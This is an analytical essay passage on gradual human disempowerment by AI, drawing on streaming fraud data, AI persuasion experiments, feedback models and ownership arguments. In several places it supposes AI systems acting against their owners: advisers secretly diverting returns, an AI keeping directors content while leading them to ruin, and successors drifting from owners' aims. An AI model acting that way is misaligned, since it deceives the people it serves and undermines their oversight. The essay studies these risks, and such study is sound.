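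Most of those plays probably have no human listener. Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of them fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent of plays across its whole catalogue, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). The fraud works because several large services divide a pot of royalties in proportion to plays. If the pot is 10 million dollars, someone whose bots generate a thousandth of all plays collects 10,000 dollars. Michael Smith, an American, used bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected more than 8 million dollars in royalties, which a court ordered him to repay.

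Other services report a similar gap. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that AI tracks make up about a third of monthly uploads to Apple Music but less than 0.5 per cent of listening. Qobuz, a smaller French service, put AI tracks at 0.38 per cent of its plays in September.

| Service | AI share of new tracks | AI share of plays | Fraudulent share of those plays |
|---|---|---|---|
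| Deezer | Over 50 per cent on peak days | 1 to 3 per cent | Up to 85 per cent (2025) |
| Apple Music | About 33 per cent | Under 0.5 per cent | No figure |
| Qobuz | No figure | 0.38 per cent | 60 per cent |

If 85 per cent of the plays of AI tracks on Deezer are fraudulent, genuine listening to those tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all plays on the service.

The comparison makes AI music look slightly less popular than it is. Uploads are all new, whereas people mostly play songs and artists they already know, and new tracks by unknown humans also reach few listeners. Apple told its business partners that 65 per cent of AI-generated songs had never been played, according to El Colombiano's *La música con IA no domina*. The data company Luminate found that about a quarter of all tracks on streaming services had no plays during 2023. AI songs do seem to fare worse than the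 rest, but Apple's figure is less remarkable than it sounds because so many tracks go unplayed anyway.

The services also keep AI music away from listeners. Deezer leaves it out of recommendations and editorial playlists, Spotify has said it will do the same, and Qobuz credits its low figure to playlists chosen by human editors. Deezer's and Qobuz's figures therefore partly reflect their own policies. Apple's share is just as low, though its recent changes mainly concern labels and fraud, so exclusion is probably not the whole explanation.

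Listeners often don't know whether the music they play is AI-generated. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). But of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, 57 per cent already had at least one such track. Deezer, which sells the detector, says it wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000 (Clubic, *Musique générée par IA*). If that is right, a library of 1,000 human-made songs would have at most about a one in ten chance of containing a false alarm, so false alarms can't explain much of the 57 per cent. Having one AI-generated track in a large library doesn't show that a listener's taste has changed, however.

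A few AI acts have found audiences. Xania Monet, an invented R&B singer, has appeared on the Billboard charts, but Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet, writes the words and uses the song generator Suno to set them to music. According to KIOS's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), Monet has a multimillion-dollar recording contract. Services can't reliably detect songs that people make with some help from AI, so these figures leave out what may be the more common use of AI in music.

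### A quarter of the web

Written text is harder to classify. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of pages on the public web now contain text that AI wrote or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. These estimates are based on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026.

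Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the answer. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and flags a share r of all pages, the true share is

(r − f) / (s − f).

For example, if a detector catches 90 per cent of AI pages, wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones and flags 25 per cent of all pages, the true share of AI pages is about 23.5 per cent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction with two detectors. They estimated the false-positive rate, f, largely from pages from before 2022, when almost nobody could have used AI to write them, and let the error rates differ by language and type of site.

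Their figure covers all the pages on the web at a given time, and new pages contain more AI writing than old ones. Graphite, a marketing firm, used a single detector to estimate that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles by late 2024, after which the share levelled off. It also found that people had written 86 per cent of the articles that appeared in Google's results, so here too AI's share of what people come across is smaller than its share of what is published.

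Visokay and colleagues' results also support this. They ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, but on only 11.6 per cent in the most connected group, which includes Harvard and the Internet Archive. Links are only a rough guide to readership. Even 11.6 per cent is a lot for institutions that people treat as authorities, although the figure includes pages that a person wrote and AI only tidied up.

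Unread pages can still matter, because developers train models on the public web. The rabbit breeder's page may have few human visitors, but it can shape how the next model writes. Models therefore already learn from culture on the web, and their training doesn't favour well-known sites as human readers do unless developers filter the data that way.

### Machines that change minds

Unlike a song or a web page, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

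Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people managed 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could earn bonuses of up to 1,000 pounds. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

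The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI's methods and their own transcripts, which helped only a little. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply, and there is no sign that it uses a psychological trick that people lack.

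In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, so the effect extends beyond answers on a scale to actual donations. All the conversations were in writing, with paid participants who had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign first has to get people to reply. People, rather than the AI, also chose every cause it argued for. The experiments show how effectively AI can spread ideas, but the people who pay for it decide which ideas it spreads.

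### Borrowed words and artificial friends

People also pick up habits from machines without anybody trying to persuade them. Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that words such as "delves" and "underscores" became far more common after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024 were written with the help of a language model. These findings mostly measure machine writing rather than a change in how people express themselves.

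Speech is better evidence of such a change. Yakura and colleagues, including Brinkmann, studied about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift", suddenly became more common in both after its release. Speakers may have been reading from scripts edited with ChatGPT, but this is less likely in unscripted podcast conversations. The spread of these words from machines to people is harmless in itself, but it matters because if speakers can pick up vocabulary without noticing, they could pick up opinions in the same way.

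Machines could play a much larger part in passing on culture as companions, since people learn many of their values from friends and partners. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to spread because few people get unlimited patience and affection from other humans. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. The survey's definition of a companion was broad, and most said they spent more time with their real friends.

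Adults seem to use general chatbots differently. Researchers from OpenAI and Harvard found in 2025 that only about 1.9 per cent of consumer messages to ChatGPT concerned relationships and personal reflection. But people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share came to nearly 50 million a day. The study did not count companion apps, which people use almost entirely for such conversations.

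### Whether the audience stays in charge

Machines could make nearly all culture without people losing control of it. If people still have the money, they will decide what sells. A song generator that doesn't suit human taste will lose to one that does, and few people will adopt an ideology that calls for their death, however many machines promote it. Competition for status adds another check. Someone who neglects friends and work to spend every evening with a flattering chatbot will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who choose better and prosper.

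The music figures support the point about demand. A vast increase in supply has barely changed what people play, and the share of Americans who think AI is a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37 per cent. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says that listeners replay an AI song they like as they would any other, but feel much less attachment to the artist, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*. A later section discusses whether such preferences will last.

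Demand protects people less well against political messages, advertising and state propaganda, because the sender pays for them and wants to change what the audience prefers. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that machines will make this kind of persuasion cheaper and more effective. Rival campaigns may cancel out some of the effect by using the same tools, but the advantage would then go to whoever could afford more of them, as it already does with advertising.

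Copying successful people works only if those people can see early enough what is harming everyone else. Smoking spread for decades before doctors established that it caused lung cancer, and for much of that time film stars made it look glamorous. The damage from an AI companion could be just as slow to appear and harder to trace. Users may also like what harms them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave unusually high ratings to conversations in which Claude risked taking over their judgement.

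The argument also depends on ordinary people keeping their money. If a small group came to own nearly everything, culture might still serve a human audience, but a tiny one. Even a prosperous public could have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are more productive than ever, with new materials and wider audiences, but have little influence on the states that surround them.

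### Language models as libraries and markets

Others object to treating AI models as participants in culture. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that models resemble writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies more than they resemble minds. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which is useful even though it leaves out most of that knowledge. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing and lets people rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

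This describes much of the evidence well. Song generators rework human music, people upload the results to collect royalties, and the Sydney personality survived in text that users and reporters wrote. The description fits the newest models less well. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were still very far from matching the human ability to build new models of the world and revise them. The proofs of autumn 2026, including a construction that experts found bizarre, are hard to describe as summaries of what people had already written.

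Even if the description were right, the worry would remain, because markets and bureaucracies aren't minds either and people have often struggled to control them. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables before 2008 and so paid little attention to the housing market. They also warn that a few companies own the models, and that models, which are most accurate about what is common in their training data, could make culture more uniform.

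The history of print and financial markets gives some grounds for optimism. Societies responded to print with editors and libel laws, and to financial markets with regulators and deposit insurance, although each took a long struggle. Something similar has begun in music. Deezer introduced labels for AI tracks in June 2025, and by September 2026 Apple, Spotify and Qobuz had introduced or promised their own. These companies had good reasons to act, because fraud was diverting royalties owed to musicians and customers wanted to know what they were hearing. A company that sells AI companions has no such reason to discourage their use, so any limits would have to come from users, courts or governments.

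## How one transfer leads to another, and whether it can be undone

A government can limit the sale of AI companions only if the companies that sell them don't decide what it does. People have often used one institution to correct another. For example, workers who couldn't get safe factories from their employers got them through parliaments. According to the last two premises of the argument, this kind of correction will fail, because the transfers add up and are hard to reverse.

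### Links between economy, state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that trouble spreads between the economy, the state and culture because each influences the others. A company that profits from replacing people with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. If it wins looser rules and a friendlier public, it can automate more and will have more to spend next time. A government can use AI to watch its citizens and shape what they read, which makes it harder for them to organise against either the government or the company. People who have grown used to machine decisions at work may also object less to them in court.

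*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because people get the values they bring to politics from culture. A distorted culture leads to bad politics, then to bad economic rules and faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but researchers dispute this. In an experiment around the 2020 American election, thousands of Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order for three months, and their political attitudes barely changed. Culture also seems an unlikely starting point at the moment, since AI writes most of the code at some companies while few people listen to the music it makes.

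A government could in principle stop one transfer from leading to another. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests one reason it might not. In its scenario, set around 2049, officials rush to provide emergency relief whenever an industry visibly collapses, and never attend to the slower decline of people's part in the economy. Elections continue, but representatives approve recommendations from systems they can't understand. The scenario is speculative, but it describes a plausible weakness in governments that mostly respond to crises.

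### Repairs that move the burden

Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxing AI and paying the money to citizens could make up for lost wages, but point out that this shifts the burden of protecting people onto the state.

Suppose 10,000 people in a town each earn 40,000 dollars a year from several hundred employers. They can change jobs, and they can strike. If machines take over the jobs and the government pays each person 40,000 dollars from a tax on AI, nobody is poorer. But the town's income now depends on one annual budget, and its people have to rely on their votes to protect themselves because they have no work to withhold. The state needs them about as little as an oil-funded state needs its citizens.

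Alaska's yearly payment to residents from its oil fund suggests that people might have some influence over such an income but be unable to count on a particular amount. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to 1,022 dollars, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. The payment became a leading issue in the next election for governor, and it reached 3,284 dollars in 2022.

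The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, supports a tax on AI but asks how a government would separate AI income from human income once people mostly work under AI direction. He also doubts that states listen to people mainly because they pay taxes, and thinks people's influence depends more on whether they can strike, rebel or refuse to work. If he is right, replacing lost tax revenue would do little to restore that influence.

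### A small model of the links

A simple model shows that the strength of these links can make a large difference. The model is only an illustration, since its numbers are invented and nobody can measure influence in units.

Suppose automation costs people 10 units of influence over the economy. For each unit they lose there, they lose b units of influence over the state. For each unit they lose over the state, they lose another a units over the economy. If E is the total loss in the economy and S the total loss in the state, then

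E = 10 + a × S and S = b × E,

which gives

E = 10 / (1 − ab).

If a and b are both 0.5, losing the original 10 units of influence over the economy makes people lose 5 units over the state, which makes them lose another 2.5 over the economy, and so on. The total loss in the economy is 13.3 units. As ab approaches 1, the total grows without limit, so in practice people lose all the influence they had.

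But the state might resist. If people who lose their jobs vote for a law that gives workers a say over automation, they gain influence over the state, so b is negative.

| a | b | Loss of influence over the economy | Change in influence over the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.3 | Loss of 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 | Loss of 47.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 8 | Gain of 4 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 13.3 | Gain of 6.7 |

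Whether the original loss grows or shrinks depends on the sign of b, the state's response. With a at 0.5, a loss of 10 grows to 13.3 if b is 0.5 and shrinks to 8 if b is −0.5. Even when it shrinks, people recover only a fifth of what they first lost.

Pushback helps only if it doesn't provoke a stronger reaction. In the last row, where both rates are negative, people gain influence over the state, but companies respond to the new law by automating faster or moving abroad. People then lose as much in the economy as if the state had made matters worse.

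Adding culture makes the spiral more dangerous. If each of the three systems passes half of its loss to each of the other two, the total grows without limit, whereas with two systems linked at the same rate it levels off at 13.3.

### Whether people would resist

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also describes harms that build up through links between systems. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her scenario for 2040, fabricated evidence has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. People could survive each of these alone, but together they leave society too fragile to recover from the next shock.

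Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account civilisation could keep running efficiently while people lose their influence over it. More frequent breakdowns would therefore be a warning sign of her scenario, but they might never appear in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts contain only reinforcing feedback, which in the model means that a and b are always positive. The objection largely holds for Kasirzadeh's account. She allows for temporary recoveries, and she mentions citizens resisting surveillance, but only as a reason for governments to watch them more closely.

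Jedlička thinks these accounts treat people as passive. People respond to what they believe is happening, so a healthy bank can fail if its customers think it is about to. If the public blames AI for layoffs, it may demand limits on AI even if bad management was the real cause. He expects organised resistance, citing recent union campaigns against AI and the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. The workers at risk now include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects AI to spread faster in some countries than others because their laws and institutions differ. The European Union, for example, may cope better with job losses because of its stronger social protection.

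He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI begin to change how it is developed. Warning people that they will lose control could then prevent that loss. Anthropic's postponement of a training run is a small example of people acting on expectations, although the public did not impose the delay.

A defender of the gradual accounts can reply that resistance needs leverage. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, but they won because the studios still needed writers. The Luddites had much less leverage, and the British government used thousands of troops against them. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI security forces to make revolt even harder, because they would not refuse orders.

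Jedlička's own account includes a reinforcing loop, in which he expects AI companies, their employees and others who depend on them to form an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends the system. This could make *a* negative, as in the table's last row. People might also never feel they have lost anything. If culture supplies the values people use to judge their situation, as *Memetic Capture* says, a change in culture could remove the wish to resist as well as the means.

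Jedlička is right that we shouldn't expect a smooth decline by default, but resistance may not change the outcome. He accepts that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also doesn't say under what conditions resistance would win. Timing is probably critical, because b could be negative while employers and governments still need people, and become positive once they don't.

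### What makes a transfer hard to reverse

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way of restoring their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes humanity's control as its ability to set and reset its goals. On either view, a society could delegate a great deal and still be in control if it could take the work back.

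People who try to take a function back from machines may first find that they have lost the skills to perform it. This may happen to doctors who use AI, and it happened to the United States Navy, which dropped celestial navigation from officers' training in the 2000s because ships had satellite positioning. The Navy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because it feared that an enemy could disrupt the satellites, and got help from the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. The Navy would have recovered the skill more slowly if every academy had dropped the subject.

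Dismissed staff are hard to replace for a similar reason. Suppose the lender that once had 63 loan officers has kept three and wants to return to 63. If each officer can train four newcomers in six months, the lender can have 15 officers after six months and all 63 after a year. But if it has kept nobody, it must hire trainers from a competitor, which won't work if its competitors have dismissed their officers too.

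Links between systems also make a transfer harder to undo. Once a lender's software receives applications from other companies' programs and sends decisions to a bank's, those programs can't use paper forms. The lender can go back to manual decisions only if its partners will accept them, or if it pays people to type everything in.

Some people will also have an interest in keeping the machines. Suppliers want to sell upgrades, managers want to protect their budgets and customers like quick answers. Jedlička notes that sunk costs and routine often make choices hard to reverse, even when the technology isn't superior. In 1846, for example, Parliament settled on a standard track width for new British railways, but the Great Western Railway had already built wider track and ran trains on some of it until 1892.

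### Dutch ballots and Irish hospitals

The Netherlands deliberately reversed its transfer of voting to machines. In 2006 about nine in ten Dutch votes were cast on electronic voting machines. That October a campaign group showed on television that someone with brief access to the most common model could replace its software and falsify the count. After a critical report from an official commission, the government withdrew the rules permitting the machines in September 2007. It chose paper ballots and red pencils in May 2008, about 19 months after the broadcast.

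Ireland bought about 7,500 machines from the same maker, used some in trials in 2002, and then abandoned them over doubts about their security. The project cost about 55 million euros, and the government sold the machines as scrap for about 70,000 euros in 2012.

These reversals were relatively easy because volunteers can learn to count ballots in an evening, and few other systems depended on the machines. The Dutch campaign also supports Jedlička's point about resistance, since a small group changed national policy by changing what people believed about the machines. The group could still appeal to a government that had to win elections.

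Irish hospitals had a much harder time falling back on manual work. On 14 May 2021 criminals encrypted many of the computers of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs public healthcare, and the HSE shut down the rest to contain the damage. Staff went back to paper. They often couldn't see patients' records or earlier scans, and some hospitals cancelled most outpatient appointments. Six days later the attackers handed over the decryption key, and the government said it had paid no ransom. Restoring almost all the software still took until 21 September, a little over four months after the attack. By early 2022 the HSE had counted about 43 million euros in immediate costs and expected the total to reach about 100 million.

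The Irish hospitals coped as well as they did because doctors and nurses were still there and could treat patients without the computers. Without those staff, the hospitals would have had no fallback. Paper only got them through the emergency, because too much of their work relied on shared records. Neither country was trying to take decisions back from AI, and in both, people still did most of the work.

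### Measuring influence before it is gone

Since reversal is easier early on, people would need to notice when they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems. Some already have data:

| System | Proposed measure | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income | Long official records |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Surveys of AI use, but few that count decisions |
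| Economy | Spending by AI without supervision | No general public figures |
| Economy | Wealth in industries that rely on AI compared with those that rely on people | Accounts and share prices, but no agreed way to classify industries |
| Culture | AI's share of what people read, watch and hear | Good for some music services, rough for the web |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships with AI | Surveys and some company data |
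| Culture | Changes in how people pass on culture | Scattered studies, such as those of borrowed words |
| State | Complexity of laws | Good for several countries |
| State | AI's role in courts, policy and security | Some official lists, with little on armed forces |
| State | Whether democratic pressure changes outcomes | Disputed research from a few countries |

Even plentiful data can mislead. Laws in the United States and Germany grew longer and more interconnected for decades before AI models could draft them, so we can't tell from complexity alone how much machines have contributed. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with opinion polls, and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that average and rich citizens usually wanted the same thing, which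 makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens' influence was already close to zero before AI arrived and has little room to fall.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the broader objection that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If AI writes all of a company's code, its engineers might have lost control of their product, or they might simply be building more of what they want. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI this way. Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring the difference by looking for signs that users have lost their judgement, but they regard gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem than the one they studied in conversations.

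thezvi asks what anyone would do if the measures revealed a problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes, required human oversight and social norms that favour human control, but they regard such limits as ways to buy time. A measure would be more useful if a law specified in advance what had to happen when it passed a certain level, because by then the people who wanted to act might have less power to insist on it.

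None of the measures in the table shows directly whether people could take a function back. A hospital or lender could test this by switching its software off for a day and recording how much of the work its staff could still do. If it repeated the test every year, it could notice a decline while some of the people who knew the work were still there to teach it.

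## Whether owning the machines keeps people in control

Most shareholders in a hospital company couldn't treat a patient or run a ward, but they still collect dividends. If people owned the machines, they might lose their jobs, their skills and the daily decisions, and still get what they want. Someone can raise this objection and accept much of the evidence for delegation. On this view, machines may take over every function, but only as a fund manager takes over a client's savings, making the decisions while the client keeps the money.

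### The case for ownership

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing. That is bad for people who live on wages, but if the owners are people, humanity as a whole loses no income. Owners wouldn't need any skill to keep up with the machines, because an AI that does what its owner wants could invest the money, read the contracts and explain the choices.

Competition doesn't obviously change this. It rewards companies that produce cheaply, and they can do that without withholding profits from their shareholders. An owner could tell an AI to make as much money as possible for 30 years, and not interfere until it was time to spend the proceeds. Meanwhile, the company would compete just as well as one that no human owned.

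AI systems might earn wages of their own, but they would probably save little. Suppose an AI can earn 10 dollars an hour and costs 1 dollar an hour to run. Anyone with a spare computer can profit by running another copy, and the copies will bid the wage down until it barely covers the cost of running them. A government could tax whatever was left and give it to people. Neither competition nor taxation is complete protection, though. Some companies earn far more than their costs for decades, because of their size or because customers find it hard to leave, and AI systems might do the same. An AI-run company might also record spending on its own ends as a business expense, leaving little profit to tax.

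The objection also applies to the production web, the group of automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that eventually uses up what people need to live. Competition explains why these companies produce so much, but not why their shareholders get so little of it. If each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, it would work as hard to secure food and oxygen as it did to build factories, and it would warn the board of the danger. An AI that keeps directors content while leading them to their deaths isn't doing what they want. If this is right, Critch's story depends on misaligned AI after all.

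A defender of Critch's story can reply that alignment comes in degrees and that small gaps add up. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserves 99.99 per cent of what the directors wanted, about 37 per cent is left. But this assumes that the errors all point the same way and that nobody corrects them. An AI that was nearly right about what its directors wanted would have reason to ask when it was unsure, unless they had told it to stop asking. The directors in the story do tell it to stop, because the meetings slow the company down.

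Owners might also fall behind because they spend money on themselves, while other companies reinvest everything. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the part of income that its owner reinvests. If the economy as a whole reinvests a share S and one owner reinvests a share s, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor G, the owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

G^(s/S − 1).

If S is 99 per cent and s is 95 per cent, the owner still has about 69 per cent of the original share when the economy is 10,000 times as large. So an owner can live well while their share shrinks only slowly. An owner who spends half the income keeps only about 1 per cent of the original share, but is still about 100 times as rich as at the start.

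### Serving a company or serving its owners

Most AI systems in business and government will work for an organisation, rather than for an individual client as a fund manager does. An AI that raises a company's share price may still not serve its shareholders. For example, if an AI saves money on filters at a chemical plant, as the company asked, a shareholder who lives downwind may lose more from the smoke than the dividends are worth.

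The people at the top of an organisation may also have less control than their titles suggest. Suppose a board overrules its AI chief executive and the share price falls by a fifth, because investors preferred the AI's plan. The directors had the right to decide, but they will hesitate to overrule the AI again. Medieval English kings had a large say in customs duties and spent the money. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but Charles III has no real say in the duties or in how the money is spent.

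David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, drew a similar comparison in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Kings once held nearly all the power but became figureheads. The English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see industry growing, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Duvenaud believes the aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

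Both examples are weaker than they first appear. English kings knew that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II fled abroad in 1688. Later monarchs gave up power more peacefully, perhaps because they remembered what had happened to Charles and James. This looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual drift. Many aristocrats made fortunes from the coal under their estates or the streets built on them. Farm rents fell sharply only from the 1870s, when cheap American grain arrived.

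Like the aristocrats, though, today's owners may own the wrong things. Someone with shares in an accountancy firm could lose everything while the owners of chip factories grew rich. The usual remedy is to own a little of every company, but some of the fastest-growing ones don't sell shares to the public. In 2025, for example, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. People with ordinary index funds did own a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google.

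The same problem is more acute for governments, because somebody has to specify whose orders their AI systems follow. If the systems obey the president personally, the president no longer needs officials who might refuse an order, and the country is on its way to a dictatorship. If they serve "the state" without obeying anyone, the president may end up signing whatever they propose. A constitution could divide the systems between the president, parliament and courts, each with power to check the others, but this would keep people in control only if the officeholders could still understand what they were approving.

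### What protects an idle owner

Shares and title deeds are worth something because courts and police enforce them. Losing property would hurt more in an economy without wages. Today, a worker whose savings disappear can earn more. If machines did all the work, nearly everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if their pension disappears.

In a transcript published by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Duvenaud says, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He imagines a small group of people who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's economy but produce nothing and decide very little. He compares each of them to a "useless head of state" and doubts that everyone else would keep respecting their property. He also discusses the erosion of property rights in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose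 Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*.

Duvenaud first expects a long, comfortable period in which goods and services get cheaper and nobody has much reason to take anything from people. The danger comes when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. A family might then live on an acre that could support millions of simulated minds, and others might regard the family as "criminally decadent".

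The figure of millions requires computers more than 100 times as energy-efficient as human brains. In a sunny place, an acre covered in solar panels yields roughly 160 kilowatts on average, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the acre could power about 8,000 simulated minds if computers were as efficient as brains. Even 8,000 would make the family's claim hard to defend to anyone who thought the simulated minds mattered as much as people.

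Keeping people alive might still be cheap. At 2 dollars a day each, food for 8 billion people costs about 6 trillion dollars a year, around 5 per cent of the world's current output. In an economy 100 times as large, it would be 0.05 per cent if food prices didn't rise. But they would rise if machines were competing for the farmland. Whether people stay comfortable then depends on whether they own the land or have to rent it, and whether anyone enforces their claim.

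Legal ownership has not always been enough for landowners to keep their land. The Grosvenor family acquired the fields that are now Mayfair and Belgravia through a marriage in 1677 and still owns much of the area. Nobody needs the family's labour, but British courts protect its property because millions of other owners rely on the same laws. In Japan, a 1946 law made absentee landlords sell their farmland to the state, which resold it to their tenants. Inflation soon made what the landlords were paid almost worthless. The law passed under American occupation, when many people wanted the land and the landlords had lost their protectors.

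Idle human owners would probably be safe as long as the companies and officials around them depended on the same property laws. They would be in more danger if a government could take human property without frightening anyone it needed. Duvenaud says he has no decisive argument that people wouldn't keep collecting some small rent forever. He claims that they would be very vulnerable, which the evidence supports better than a prediction that they would lose everything.

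Specialists may also count on institutions outside their own field to protect people. For example, an economist may expect the state to secure everyone's income, while a political scientist expects wealthy citizens to keep the state in check. A contributor to the discussion of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* calls this a fallacy. Another contributor reasonably asks pessimists why modern economies, which already support many people who don't work, would stop doing so. Part of the answer is that those people have relatives who work, vote and pay taxes. In a fully automated economy, they would have to rely on relatives who owned assets.

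### Owners and their advisers

A client who knows nothing about investment can judge a fund manager by comparing the returns with the market average. Owners could judge their AI advisers the same way when the results can be measured. They would find it harder to judge advice on whether a merger would leave any person able to stop the merged company.

Comparing an adviser's returns with the market average also fails if every adviser has the same fault. If all of them diverted 1 per cent of their clients' returns for their own purposes, the market average would fall too, and no client would look worse off than the others. Truthful advisers would report the loss. But a few companies train most of the leading models, so a fault in one model's honesty could affect a large share of the world's owners at once.

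Owners can lose control even when their AIs advise them truthfully. Suppose an AI truthfully tells its owner that it can build a more profitable successor, with a 90 per cent chance that the successor will do what the owner wants. An owner under pressure from rivals might accept. After seven such steps, the chance that the current AI still does what the owner wants is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent.

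Being more careful makes an owner more likely to lose to a competitor. Suppose two companies are racing to build a system that will win a whole market, and either could be up to four months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If one stops for a month to check that its AI does what its owners want, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. That risk may be worth taking once. But if every new generation of AI needs another month of checks, the careful company takes the same risk each time and would probably lose in the end. A great deal therefore depends on whether researchers can solve alignment permanently or have to keep working on it for each generation.

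Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive. A household might have a delegate that reads its contracts, votes its shares and raises objections on its behalf. This would help most with complexity, because people wouldn't need to understand every decision if their delegate did. But Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable systems for themselves, because they won't want citizens to have an AI that could organise a coup or an effective protest. A household's delegate would then have to argue against a much more capable system.

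Advisers may also change what their owners want. Economists usually take preferences as given and ask who has the money to satisfy them, but people get many of their preferences from what they read and whom they talk to. People can strongly influence what others want without having much money. In November 2025 the social network X began to show where accounts were based, and several popular accounts that posed as American patriots appeared to be run from Nigeria, Bangladesh and other countries. Their readers included people much richer than the people writing the posts.

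An owner might therefore give machines more power without losing money or being lied to. An ageing billionaire might come to see AI as humanity's worthy successor and leave everything to a foundation that an AI runs. Another might accept a century of wealth and influence in exchange for letting the AI do as it pleased afterwards. On the night of 4 August 1789, French nobles who had read Enlightenment philosophers voted to give up their feudal privileges. Peasants were burning nobles' houses at the time, so it is hard to tell how far the reading had persuaded them.

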